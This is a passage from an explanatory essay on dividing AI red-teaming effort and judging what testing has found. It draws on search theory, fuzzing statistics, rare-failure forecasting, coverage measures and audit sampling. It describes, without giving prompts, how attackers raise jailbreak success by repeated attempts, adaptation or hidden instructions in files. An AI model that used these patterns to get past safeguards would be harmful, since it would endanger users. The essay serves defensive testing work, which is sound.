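The US Navy had a similar problem in the Second World War, when it had to decide where to look for enemy submarines. Richardson's *Search Theory* (1986) traces the field to Bernard Koopman and colleagues in the navy's antisubmarine research group. Searchers later used the group's methods to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and the submarine Scorpion in 1968.

Koopman's *The Optimum Distribution of Searching Effort* (1957) uses a detection formula of the same form as the invented organisation's. The resulting rule is to keep moving effort to wherever the next hour is worth most, until the last hour is worth the same everywhere.

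Suppose the team has 8 pair-weeks for three products. Finding the flaws would be worth 100 units in the medication adviser, 60 in the contract drafter and 20 in the meeting summariser. These figures already include the chance that a flaw exists and the chance that the owner acts in time, so multiplying them by the detection rate gives the value of a test. For a product worth w, t pair-weeks of testing are worth

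w × (1 − exp(−0.4t))

and at that point further testing adds value at a rate of

0.4 × w × exp(−0.4t)

per pair-week. If this rate is higher for the adviser than for the drafter, moving an hour from the drafter to the adviser raises the total. The team can't improve the split any further once the rates are equal.

The term w × exp(−0.4t) is the value the testers have not yet found. Since 0.4 is the same for all three products, equal rates mean equal unfound value, which we can call u. Each product then gets

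t = 2.5 × ln(w/u)

pair-weeks. The three times add up to 8 when u is about 17, which gives 4.4 pair-weeks to the adviser, 3.2 to the drafter and 0.4 to the summariser. Together they are worth 129.

The team can reach this split one step at a time. It works only on the adviser for 1.3 pair-weeks, until the adviser's unfound value falls to 60. Then it divides its time equally between the adviser and the drafter until both are down to 20, which happens after 6.8 pair-weeks in total. The summariser isn't worth starting until then, and the three products share the remaining 1.2 pair-weeks. A product worth less than 17 would get nothing. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives the same kind of threshold for areas of sea.

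Richardson explains that when returns diminish steadily and the target doesn't change, a team that makes the best use of each hour also makes the best use of its total time. The team therefore doesn't need to know its exact budget in advance. If a tester left after five pair-weeks, the time already spent would still have been well divided.

Koopman was looking for one object, but each AI product may have its own flaws. When testers find a serious flaw early, they should reconsider the plan instead of simply continuing for the scheduled time.

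### How much precision pays

The best split is only slightly better than some much simpler ones:

| Split | Adviser | Drafter | Summariser | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 4.4 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 129 |
| In proportion to value | 4.4 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 128 |
| Two full engagements | 4 | 4 | 0 | 128 |
| Equal | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 118 |
| Everything on the adviser | 8 | 0 | 0 | 96 |

Two standard engagements do as well as a split in proportion to value, and they avoid setting up a third test that would last about two days. Spending all the time on the most valuable product, the adviser, does much worse, because the last four pair-weeks there add only 16 units, while four on the drafter would add 48.

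Moderate mistakes in the estimates also do little damage. If the drafter were worth 100 and the adviser 60, the planned split would still be worth about 125. If testers found flaws at half the assumed rate, the planned split would be worth 88, compared with 90 for the best possible split. But if the team had the order backwards, and the summariser was worth 100 and the adviser 20, its plan would be worth only 75, and an equal split would have been far better. A team should therefore spend its planning time looking for gross errors in the ranking, and can round engagements to whole weeks.

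Products also differ in how easy they are to test. Suppose the adviser's flaws appeared so rarely that its value in the detection formula fell from 0.4 to 0.02. A first pair-week on the adviser would then be worth about 2. If the team gave all 8 pair-weeks to the other two products, even the last hours there would add 2.8 per pair-week, so under Koopman's rule the adviser would get no testing time. It would still be as dangerous as before, so the organisation would have to protect users by other means, such as limiting what the adviser can do.

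In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) studied a similar choice about how to divide a language model's fixed number of attempts among many problems. In at least 13 of the 221 papers Bae surveyed, the hardest problems get the most attempts. This works well when the model can solve most of them, but on hard sets it wastes attempts on problems the model has almost no chance of solving.

Information about the problems mattered more than the rule for dividing attempts. On the hardest set, the share of problems solved rose from 14% to 27% when Bae allocated attempts using a related model's past results on the same problems. Without such results, no rule that Bae tried did better than taking the problems in turn. The tasks were in mathematics, code and formal proof, where software can verify success, so the figures don't apply to red teaming. But the results suggest that a record of which products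 earlier testers broke would help more than a better rule for dividing effort.

### Why later flaws cost more

The detection formula treats every serious flaw as equally easy to find. If half were easy, with a detection rate of 0.7, and half were hard, with a rate of 0.1, the average would still be 0.4, but a full engagement would find 63% of the flaws instead of 80%, and eight pair-weeks would find 77% instead of 96%. About nine in ten of the flaws left after a full engagement would be hard ones, which testers who extended it would find slowly.

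In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how the effort required rises when software does the searching. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The researchers ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, for a total of more than four years of processor time.

With 512 times as many machines, the time to find the same set of known vulnerabilities fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. But finding each additional vulnerability in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps by two. To see why, suppose a program has flaws that take an average of one, two, four, eight hours and so on to find. Doubling the effort finds roughly one more flaw, however much effort has already gone in.

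Böhme and Falk estimated the results for these larger fleets by rescaling the timings of recorded runs, without running the fleets themselves. They assumed that the machines would share work perfectly, so a real fleet would need more machine time. One program also broke the pattern, because the amount of code reached rose suddenly after a long slow period.

The increasing effort needed to find new bugs can favour the defender. In Böhme and Falk's example, Google fuzzes its software for a month on 2.5 million machines and fixes the five new critical bugs it finds. Their law suggests that an attacker with twice as many machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another in a month. This estimate holds only if the attacker uses the same fuzzer in the same way.

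Human testers can change their approach when they stop finding things, so the effort needed for each new finding may rise more slowly. Still, *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (2020), which describes an assembly-line process for finding bugs, offers evidence that human teams are also more effective when they work breadth-first.

### Judging what remains

A real team has to estimate its discovery rate from what its testers find. One way is to plot the number of distinct flaws found against testing time and fit a curve that levels off, which software engineers call a reliability growth curve.

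Suppose testers find 9 flaws of all kinds in their first pair-week, 6 in the second and 4 in the third. Each count is two thirds of the one before. If that continues, the product has 27 flaws, with 8 still to be found, and the next pair-week will find two or three. But a small change in the counts can change this estimate a lot. If the testers had found 5 flaws in the third pair-week instead of 4, fitting the same kind of curve would leave about 13 still to be found.

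This simple curve assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, that testers work at a steady pace with the same methods, and that repairs don't add new flaws. A team will rarely find enough serious flaws to fit a curve to them alone, so it also has to assume that they follow the same pattern as minor ones. A new method can make any such curve jump. In one fuzzing run in Böhme's *STADS* (2018), the fuzzer reached 70.5% of a program's code in ten minutes. Extrapolation predicted 71.7% after five more minutes, but the fuzzer reached 83.3% because it had adapted its inputs to what it had found.

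#### Findings seen only once

The Good-Turing estimate uses repeated findings, instead of a curve, to estimate the chance that the next test will reveal something new. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* says I. J. Good and Alan Turing used it while breaking the German navy's Enigma ciphers. If many findings have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all. The chance of a new finding is roughly the number of findings seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests.

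Suppose a tool sends 1,000 randomly generated attacks to the customer-service agent, and 37 succeed. They exploit six different weaknesses, which turn up 20, 9, 4, 2, 1 and 1 times. Because two weaknesses turn up only once, the chance that the next attack exposes a new one is about 2 in 1,000, and the team should expect to run about 500 more attacks to find one.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many weaknesses are still missing. It squares the number of weaknesses seen once and divides by double the number seen twice, which gives 2² ÷ (2 × 1), or 2. With so few rare findings, the estimate is rough. If one of the weaknesses seen once had turned up again, the estimate would have been 0.25.

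Böhme borrowed both formulas from ecologists, who use them to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In fuzzing, the "species" can be the different paths that inputs take through a program. An input that triggers a new kind of crash also counts as a new path, so the chance of finding a new path is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new crash. This limit can be estimated before anyone has found a vulnerability.

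In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer ran on an image-processing library for a week without a crash. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, the number of such paths had fallen to 95, and the chance to about 0.8 in a million.

The time since the last discovery would have been misleading on its own. It was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and only 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, so discovery seemed to be speeding up when it had slowed almost tenfold. By 24 hours, the fuzzer had found an estimated 98% of the paths it could reach. Six more days raised this to 99.7%.

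The estimate assumes that each test is a random draw from the same process. A red team also has to sort its findings consistently, but it is not obvious when two ways of tricking a chatbot are the same weakness. If the testers count every new wording as a new weakness, nearly every weakness will appear only once and the estimate will be far too high. Böhme also points out that the result covers only inputs the fuzzer could generate, so a team whose tool writes attacks only in English learns nothing from it about attacks in Thai.

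Even when testing is random, Good-Turing can keep testers at work too long. Lee and Böhme (2025) show in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that one input can reach a thousand new pieces of code. Good-Turing counts each piece as a separate finding seen once, so it can overestimate the chance of a new discovery. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece of code seen only once. For the database program SQLite, the chance of a new discovery fell below one in a thousand after about 6 minutes of fuzzing. Their estimate reached that level after 7 minutes, while Good-Turing took almost 6 hours. A red team can make the same correction by counting an attack once, however many weaknesses it exposes.

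#### Two independent testers

A team can also estimate how many flaws remain by having two pairs test the same product without sharing notes. Suppose one pair finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second pair found half of the first pair's flaws, so it probably finds about half of all flaws, which would put the total at about 20. The two pairs have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain.

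This calculation assumes that the pairs work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If some are much easier, both pairs will find the easy ones, and the large overlap will make the search look nearly complete. For example, if a product has 10 flaws that everyone finds and 20 that each pair has only a 10% chance of finding, each pair would find about 12, with 10 in common. The calculation would put the total at about 14, all of them already found, when 16 more remained. This problem is especially likely when testers have similar training or use the same AI tools.

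Comparing two pairs' findings on the same product may take little extra effort. Under the detection formula, two pairs that each spend 2 pair-weeks on a product together have the same 80% chance of finding a given flaw as one pair that spends 4. But in practice both pairs have to learn how the product works, so the team should probably keep this method for a few high-tier products.

### Forecasting rare failures

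Language models are also hard to test because the same request can get 999 safe answers and then a harmful one. A red team will probably miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations, but a product with a million conversations a month would produce about ten of them a month.

Measuring such rates directly takes very many trials. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to learn whether security training had made a model's failures rarer. Two thousand trials per model typically produced no failures, which wasn't enough to estimate the rates, and the comparison needed a few hundred thousand trials in total. According to *SCARCE* (2026), one standard method needs about 10 million samples to estimate a probability of one in 100,000. A method that works through a series of intermediate thresholds needs only about 100,000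 samples, but it chooses each threshold from the same samples it uses for the estimate, so the result depends on the sequence of thresholds it happened to choose.

Researchers have therefore tried to forecast rare failures from smaller tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. For up to 1,000 of these requests, they measured the probability p, however small, that a Claude model would give a particular harmful answer. They converted each p to −log(−log p), fitted a straight line to the ten highest values against the logarithm of the number of requests, and extended the line to larger numbers of requests.

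Forecasts based on 900 requests came within a factor of ten of the highest probability among 90,000 requests 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Most of the tests also checked for one fixed sentence, so a harmful answer worded differently didn't count.

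Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether a tester with a fixed budget should buy many attacks written by a cheap model or fewer written by a stronger one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. As with the three-product split, the method helped most when the difference was large. When one option was more than a hundred times better, the choice was right 79% of the time.

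An attacker can also repeat the same request until it works. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used 100 attempts at each harmful request to predict what share would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The prediction comes from

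share resisting N attempts = share resisting n attempts × (n/N)^α

where α depends on how much the chance of success varies between requests. If 60% of requests resist 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 30% will resist 1,000. A product that seems to block most attacks would then fail on 70% of requests against a more patient attacker.

The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. Testers who try each method only once may therefore discard the one a persistent attacker would prefer. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the chances of success follow a Beta distribution. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values may not hold for a different set of requests.

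Even a good estimate of the overall failure rate doesn't show which requests are dangerous. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sent 5,694 requests to the small model Qwen 2.5 7B five times each, then 150 times each in a separate run. The share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of requests that produced at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554.

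They then tried to predict which of the apparently safe requests would fail in the longer run. Testing the 10% that their model ranked as most suspect found 25.4% of these hidden failures. Choosing the requests most similar to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well, and a small team could easily do the same. However, the automated grader agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of answers, so some of the hidden failures may be grading errors.

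### Attackers who adapt

All these estimates assume that future attempts will resemble past ones, which isn't true of an attacker who learns from each attempt. In the Good-Turing example, the chance of 2 in 1,000 describes the team's own tool. An attacker who notices that the customer-service agent behaves oddly when a message contains a table may spend the next hundred attempts on tables and succeed on the third. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts don't cover attackers who adjust to the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that jailbreaks can make rare failures much more common.

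The error can be large for fuzzers that learn from their own results. These fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and build on it, so each success changes the chance of the next. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators on such fuzzers, using eight programs. One estimator put the chance of a new discovery at least 100 times too low, on average, for every program. The other two were typically 10 to 100 times too high. Underestimating is more dangerous because testers may stop while discoveries are still likely.

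An attacker can also respond to the team's plan. Nakai (1988) distinguishes searches for objects that stay still or move by a fixed rule from searches for a target that evades on purpose. Koopman's rule applies to the first kind, while researchers usually treat the second as a game between two players. If attackers guess that products like the meeting summariser get no engagements, they may start there, particularly if the summariser shares a component with something more valuable.

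### What testers can promise when they stop

Testers can still justify stopping by comparing the value of their next options. Iida (1984) studied searches with a cost for each unit of time and a reward for each find. In these searches, continuing until detection is worthwhile only if the reward is large enough. A red team that spends another week on a product mainly gives up work it could have done elsewhere. After three pair-weeks on the contract drafter, a fourth would be worth about 6.0 units. A first pair-week on the untouched summariser would be worth 6.6, so the team should move on unless setting up the new test would use up the small difference.

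When the team stops finding new flaws in a product, it should try a different method before ending the engagement. It could give a tester who hasn't seen the notes two days with the product, or switch to a different kind of attack. If that quickly exposes a new flaw, the earlier testers had run out of ideas while there were still flaws to find, and the engagement should continue.

The final report should describe the search in enough detail for a reader to judge its limits. For example, the testers might write that they spent four pair-weeks on version 12 of the customer-service agent with an ordinary customer's access, tried 1,200 attacks of five kinds, and found no new weakness in the last 400. They can promise that they did this work and had a better use for the next week, but not that the agent will withstand a sixth kind of attack or someone with an employee's password.

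## What coverage measures show and what they miss

A report that lists everything the testers tried doesn't show how much more they could have tried. Coverage is a way to measure this. It is the share of a defined list that testing has touched, so it depends on what is on the list and who wrote it. A red team may meet four kinds:

| Kind of coverage | Denominator | Who usually chooses it |
|---|---|---|
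| Products tested | Every product in the inventory | Whoever keeps the inventory |
| Threats tried | Every threat on a list | The author of the list, or of the testers' instructions |
| Inputs or behaviours exercised | For example, every line of a program's code, or every request in a sample | The maker of the measuring tool or the sample |
| Combinations exercised | Every pair, triple or larger group of listed conditions | The tester who lists the conditions and decides how many to combine |

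The same testing can score very differently depending on the coverage measure. Suppose testers try all ten threats on their list against the customer-service agent. The agent works in five languages, but they test it only in English. They have covered 100% of the threats and 20% of the threat-language pairs. If they test nothing else that year, they have covered less than 1% of the products.

The denominator can also be incomplete. If the organisation runs 150 AI products and its inventory lists 120, a team that tests all 120 will report full coverage and miss 30 products.

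### What full product coverage can hide

The invented team could reach 100% product coverage by giving every product a light check, in the same time as 15 full engagements. Suppose 12 of the 120 products have a serious flaw, and the team picks the 15 at random:

| | 120 light checks | 15 full engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | 100% | 12.5% |
| Detection rate | 18% | 80% |
| Flawed products found | 2.2 | 1.2 |
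| Chance of a serious flaw after a clean result | 8.3% | 2.2% |

Even if the team tested every product, about ten of the 12 flawed ones would still pass. A manager who read that coverage was complete would probably not guess this. Each product had a 10% chance of a serious flaw before the check, and a clean result lowers that chance only slightly.

Testers still find more flawed products with light checks than with engagements on randomly chosen products, because the first hours of a test are the most productive under the detection formula. If testers first needed a quarter of a pair-week to learn how each product works, this advantage would nearly disappear, and they would find between 1.1 and 1.2 flawed products under either plan.

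Full engagements are better than light checks for finding flaws if the team can pick products that are at least about twice as likely as average to be flawed. In the screening example, a quarter of the flagged products had a serious flaw, and 15 full engagements on products like those would find three. Light checks suit a team that doesn't have the information to pick such products.

A light check that finds no problems provides weak assurance about any one product. A full engagement that finds none provides much stronger assurance, but only about that product, unless the team chose the 15 products for full engagements at random.

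### Code coverage and the number of tests

Software engineers have long measured code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. A test can't find a bug in a line it never runs. But running a faulty line doesn't always expose the fault, so high coverage doesn't prove that the code works.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) measured how closely a test suite's coverage is related to its ability to catch faults. They took five large Java programs with existing tests and drew 31,000 random sets of those tests, each containing 3 to 3,000 tests. They then made thousands of small changes to each program, such as reversing a condition, and counted how many of these artificial faults each set caught.

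Coverage correlated strongly with the number of faults a test set caught, partly because larger sets have higher coverage and also catch more faults. Across sets of all sizes, the correlations ran from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 means that ranking the sets by coverage also ranks them perfectly by faults caught. When the researchers compared only sets of the same size, the correlation for the date-handling program Joda Time fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the set.

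Stricter kinds of coverage did no better. The strictest kind that Inozemtseva and Holmes measured closely resembles what a US aviation standard requires for the most critical aircraft software, and they suggest that this requirement may raise expenses without necessarily improving quality. They would use coverage to find under-tested parts of a program, not as a target.

Holmes later co-wrote a partial rebuttal. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) point out that coverage and test set size rise together, so holding one constant leaves little for the other to explain. Developers also write tests to exercise something specific rather than picking them at random until they have 30, so the number of tests is a by-product.

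The rebuttal also identifies a statistical problem in studies that measure only whether a set of tests found one particular fault. For one fault in the data, a random tenth of the available tests would find it 91% of the time. Because so few sets would miss that fault, even a perfect measure of test quality could reach a correlation of only about 0.56 with detection.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues therefore ran a different experiment on 231 real faults. They built sets of tests by adding only tests that raised coverage, and compared them with random sets of the same size. The sets chosen for coverage were more likely to find the fault. But when the researchers took a set that found the fault and removed the tests that weren't needed to maintain its coverage, the smaller set was often much less able to find the fault.

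Both papers are consistent with the view that coverage helps a red team choose what to test next but is poor evidence that it has tested enough. A team that reports coverage should also report how much testing produced it.

Artificial faults may be more useful to a red team than coverage. The invented team's 18% detection rate for light checks is an assumption, but someone could measure the rate by planting ten known weaknesses in a copy of a product and counting how many a light check finds. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than real ones, so the measured rate would probably be too high.

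### Testing by category and testing at random

A list of threats divides possible attacks into categories, and covering the list means trying at least one attack from each. In 1984 the software researchers Duran and Ntafos used simulations to compare this approach with random selection and found little difference, even though random selection can leave some categories out.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, repeated Duran and Ntafos's simulation, which divided a program's possible inputs into 25 categories. Each category had a 2% chance of being one where the program almost always failed, and in the others it failed on less than 5% of inputs. One test from each category found at least one failure 75% of the time, while 25 tests chosen at random did so 66% of the time. In the original simulation, 32 random tests were enough to match 25 chosen by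 category.

The simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs, a rate Hamlet and Taylor consider far too high for released software. That rate is less unrealistic for AI under attack, since about 3% of attempts in the later Gray Swan AI competition succeeded.

Hamlet and Taylor then varied the set-up to learn when categories help. Making each category more uniform had little effect. The advantage over random testing grew when the failures were in categories that random tests rarely reached. They concluded that categories help only when they direct more tests to places where failures are likely.

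Dividing tests into categories can also make testing worse, as Weyuker and Jeng showed mathematically in 1991. Suppose 90% of the requests to the customer-service agent are plain questions and 10% include a file. The agent fails on 1.8% of all requests, and all the failures are in one of the two categories. The table shows the chance that 100 tests find at least one failure.

| Where the failures are | 100 random requests | 50 from each category | 90 plain, 10 with a file |
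|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions (2% fail) | 84% | 64% | 84% |
| Requests with a file (18% fail) | 84% | Over 99% | 86% |

Dividing the tests equally is excellent if the files are the problem and bad if they aren't. Dividing them in proportion to the size of each category is never worse than testing at random, wherever the failures are. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) explains that no other division has this guarantee. The paper calls proportional division a conservative rule for testers who know nothing about where failures lie, and accepts that those who know something may do better with another division.

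Red teams usually know something about where the risks are. For example, they have good reason to suspect that files from strangers are more dangerous than plain questions, so they should give those files more than a tenth of the tests. Categories are also essential for finding rare catastrophes, which random tests would almost never reach. But a team that gives every threat equal time just because each is listed separately is assuming that the list's author divided the threats sensibly.

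Drawing up categories also takes time, and a red team that spends a day refining its threat list has one less day for attacks. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* models an ideal systematic method that never tests the same kind of error twice, and examines how long its analysis can take before random testing becomes more efficient.

### Combinations of conditions

Some failures appear only when several conditions occur together. An assistant might handle Thai safely and attached files safely, but obey hidden instructions in a file written in Thai. Testing each condition separately would miss this failure.

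Testing every combination of conditions is rarely practical, but it may not be necessary. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found that failures in several kinds of software came from combinations of relatively few conditions. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, failures in medical device software involved one to four interacting variables, and all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports on software involved six or fewer.

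If no failure needs more than three conditions, testers only have to cover every three-way combination, and each test covers many of these at once. A program with 34 on-off settings has about 17 billion possible configurations, but a single test covers 5,984 three-way combinations. In an example of about that size from AFCEA, a defence-technology association, 33 tests cover every three-way combination and 522 cover every six-way one.

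How many conditions to combine is a choice, and it can change the score a great deal. NIST lists coverage figures for one set of tests of spacecraft control software:

| Conditions combined | Share of combinations covered |
|---|---|
| 2 | 94% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 5 | 54% |

An engineer could truthfully report coverage of either 94% or 54% for the same tests. Stopping once every pair is covered is also risky. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) cite studies in which testing all pairs could identify anywhere from 50% to 97% of faults.

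The main difficulty in applying Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo's six-variable limit to AI products is that they state it only for software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. A chatbot's behaviour depends on the whole conversation. An attacker may need twelve messages in the right order, and the exact wording can matter. No one can list all the possible wordings as settings, so the limit may not hold for jailbreaks.

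The method is still useful for the parts of a product that have settings. Suppose the customer-service agent, with its five languages, also serves three kinds of user and has three on-off settings for files, tools and a filter. That makes 120 combinations, but 15 well-chosen set-ups cover every pair of options. The testers could spread their attacks over those 15 instead of making them all in the default set-up. They would still have to try many attacks in each, and would miss a failure that depends on something they left off the list, such as conversation length.

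### Neuron coverage

A neural network runs much the same code for every input, so testers learn little from its code coverage. Researchers have tried to create an equivalent for these networks. One such measure, neuron coverage, is the share of the network's units, called neurons, whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Researchers hoped that tests that activate more neurons would expose more faults.

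Changing the threshold alone can change a test's neuron coverage score. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a six-neuron network in which the same test covers 67% of the neurons with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

The researchers then tested neuron coverage on eight networks, six that classified images and two that steered cars. They altered two standard methods of fooling such networks to also activate more neurons, and generated 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images. If neuron coverage were a good measure, the sets with higher coverage should have fooled the networks more often. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive relationship, and 33 showed a negative one. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less realistic.

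Some earlier studies found that tests with high neuron coverage exposed many faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults probably came from the search for adversarial inputs, not from the coverage. A hard enough attack on a network will find failures and also activate some extra neurons.

Newer versions of the measure have problems too. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* criticises a leading one because its score doesn't always rise as testers add tests, and can depend on the order of the tests. These experiments show that a measure can resemble code coverage and still mislead testers. They used image networks much smaller than today's language models, so they don't prove that every internal measure would fail on a chatbot.

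### Coverage measures for AI red teaming

Red teams that test language models mostly use coverage measures that don't require access to the model's internals. One is the share of entries in a threat taxonomy (an organised list of harms) that testers have tried. The score depends on how the taxonomy divides the harms and how testers interpret each one.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some instructions were simply to find any bad behaviour, while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two teams could therefore mark the same threat as covered for the same product after doing very different tests.

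The researchers also ran an experiment in which they rewrote instructions that five organisations had written for human testers, covering three kinds of harm at three levels of detail each. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one specified loss of life, and the narrowest asked about making a particular poison. A language model then followed each of the 45 versions to attack five other models, making 22,500 attacks in all.

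The broadest and narrowest versions of the instructions both led to more successful attacks than the middle one. Including examples of harm was associated with more successful attacks, and defining the harm with fewer. The main patterns also appeared when a frontier model was both attacker and target. The results support Feffer and colleagues' view that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery", although human testers may respond differently to the same instructions.

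Other measures score the diversity of attacks. Zymet and colleagues count how many different harmful requests appear in the successful attacks and measure how similar the attacks are in meaning. This corrects a fault in plain success rates, since a tool that repeats one trick a thousand times may have found only one weakness. But a diversity score only compares the attacks with each other, not with the full range of possible attacks, so it doesn't show how much the testers left out. For example, five thousand varied attacks could all be in English and typed by the user, with none hidden in a file.

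A coverage grid lists risks along one side and attack methods along the other, and its score is the share of cells tested. That score depends on how finely the author divides each side. Ten risks and ten methods make 100 cells, and an automated tool could reach 100% coverage in minutes. Zymet and colleagues drew on about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics. Combining one request with two tactics gives over 8 trillion possibilities, so 10,000 attempts would cover about a billionth of them. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of how thoroughly anyone has tested the model.

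No published evidence appears to show that any of these measures predicts which failures users or attackers will find later. Feffer and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded during the experiment, and Zymet and colleagues measured success and diversity during their runs. Both studies are useful for comparing ways of testing, but neither shows that a product with higher coverage at release has fewer incidents afterwards.

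An organisation could investigate this by recording each product's coverage at release and counting its serious incidents over the next year. It would need to compare products with similar amounts of testing and use. Otherwise, it might mistake the effect of the extra weeks of work that raised coverage for an effect of coverage itself, as happened in the early studies of code coverage. The invented team, with about 30 engagements a year, would need many years to learn much. A company that runs over 100 operations a year could learn sooner, and several companies could pool their records.

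### Using coverage without chasing it

The best argument for measuring coverage is that it shows what nobody tested. A list of findings can't show this, because a threat is missing from the list whether nobody tested it or the product resisted it. Statistical estimates of undiscovered flaws can't show it either, because they apply only to the kinds of attack that testers used.

In the literature review that Sinha and colleagues draw on, every AI red-teaming paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting its ordinary software. The 69 papers on conventional cyber red teaming covered more stages of an engagement, but none described an attack on an AI component. Each group could have kept finding flaws for years without noticing what it was missing. Majumdar and colleagues point to two other gaps, writing that most testing is limited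 to English and that most AI experts fail to consider attacks by insiders.

*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* argues generally that an untested combination is a part of the input space where nobody has shown that the software works correctly. Untested combinations aren't all equally risky, so the team should test those where a failure would do the most harm and may reasonably leave others untested.

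In the invented organisation, a grid of the 12 high-tier products and ten threats would have 120 cells. If the column for insider attacks is empty, the team has found an important gap in its testing after a few hours of record-keeping. It could then try such an attack on the medication adviser first.

Setting a target, such as covering 90% of the grid, gives the team a reason to raise its score in ways that make the testing worse. The team could meet that target by spending one person-hour on each of 108 cells, which would take about 1.4 pair-weeks, while full engagements on the same 12 products take 48. It could also merge two difficult threats into one, or drop a threat that takes specialist knowledge to test.

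Evidence from software testing suggests this danger exists even when nobody is cheating. When Chen, Gopinath and colleagues cut sets of tests down to what full coverage required, the sets lost much of their power to find faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues mostly got worse results when they increased neuron coverage.

A team can reduce the temptation by recording the time spent and methods used in each cell instead of a tick. An entry such as "three days, files and email, English and Thai" is harder to mistake for proof of safety. Someone who isn't judged on the score should maintain the list of threats. Managers should see which cells are empty as well as the percentage.

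Testers also need time to look for problems that fit none of the columns, such as GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices. If the invented team had filled all 120 cells and then found a new kind of threat in one product, it would have to add a column of 12 cells, 11 of them empty. Its coverage would fall from 100% to 92%, even though the new threat might be its most useful finding of the year.

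## Random samples and what a clean result proves

If nobody has tested 90 of the organisation's 120 products, the team can't tell from the coverage figure how many of the 90 have serious flaws. It can't work this out from the results for the other 30 either if it chose them for looking risky, because those 30 are probably flawed more often than the 90, and the team doesn't know by how much.

Financial auditors of US-listed companies follow standards set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). One of these, *AS 1105*, allows auditors to pick out items that are suspicious, unusual or prone to error, but the results from those items "cannot be projected to the entire population".

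To learn about the rest, auditors use audit sampling, which the PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines as testing some items in a group to judge the whole group. Every item must have a chance of selection. If an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items chosen this way and finds $3,000 of overstatement, the auditor estimates $60,000 of overstatement across all 1,000.

A random draw makes this projection possible because a flawed product is as likely to be drawn as a sound one, even if nobody knows what makes a product flawed. The sample may still be unrepresentative by chance, but the team can calculate how likely that is.

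Other errors can occur no matter how the team draws its sample. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk. In its example, an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts in a company's books can't discover debts the company never recorded. Similarly, a red team that samples from the inventory learns nothing about products missing from it. To find those products, the team could sample purchase records or network logs and check whether each AI service it finds is in the inventory.

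The team must also test the products it drew. If an owner refuses access and the team substitutes a more convenient product, the sample is no longer random. For some tests, auditors following PCAOB standards ordinarily count an item they can't examine as a failure, and a red team could do the same.

### Twelve clean results from the low tier

Suppose someone outside the team draws 12 of the 72 low-tier products at random, and the testers find no serious flaw in any of them. To work out how many of the 72 could still be flawed, statisticians usually rule out any number that would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest number left is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

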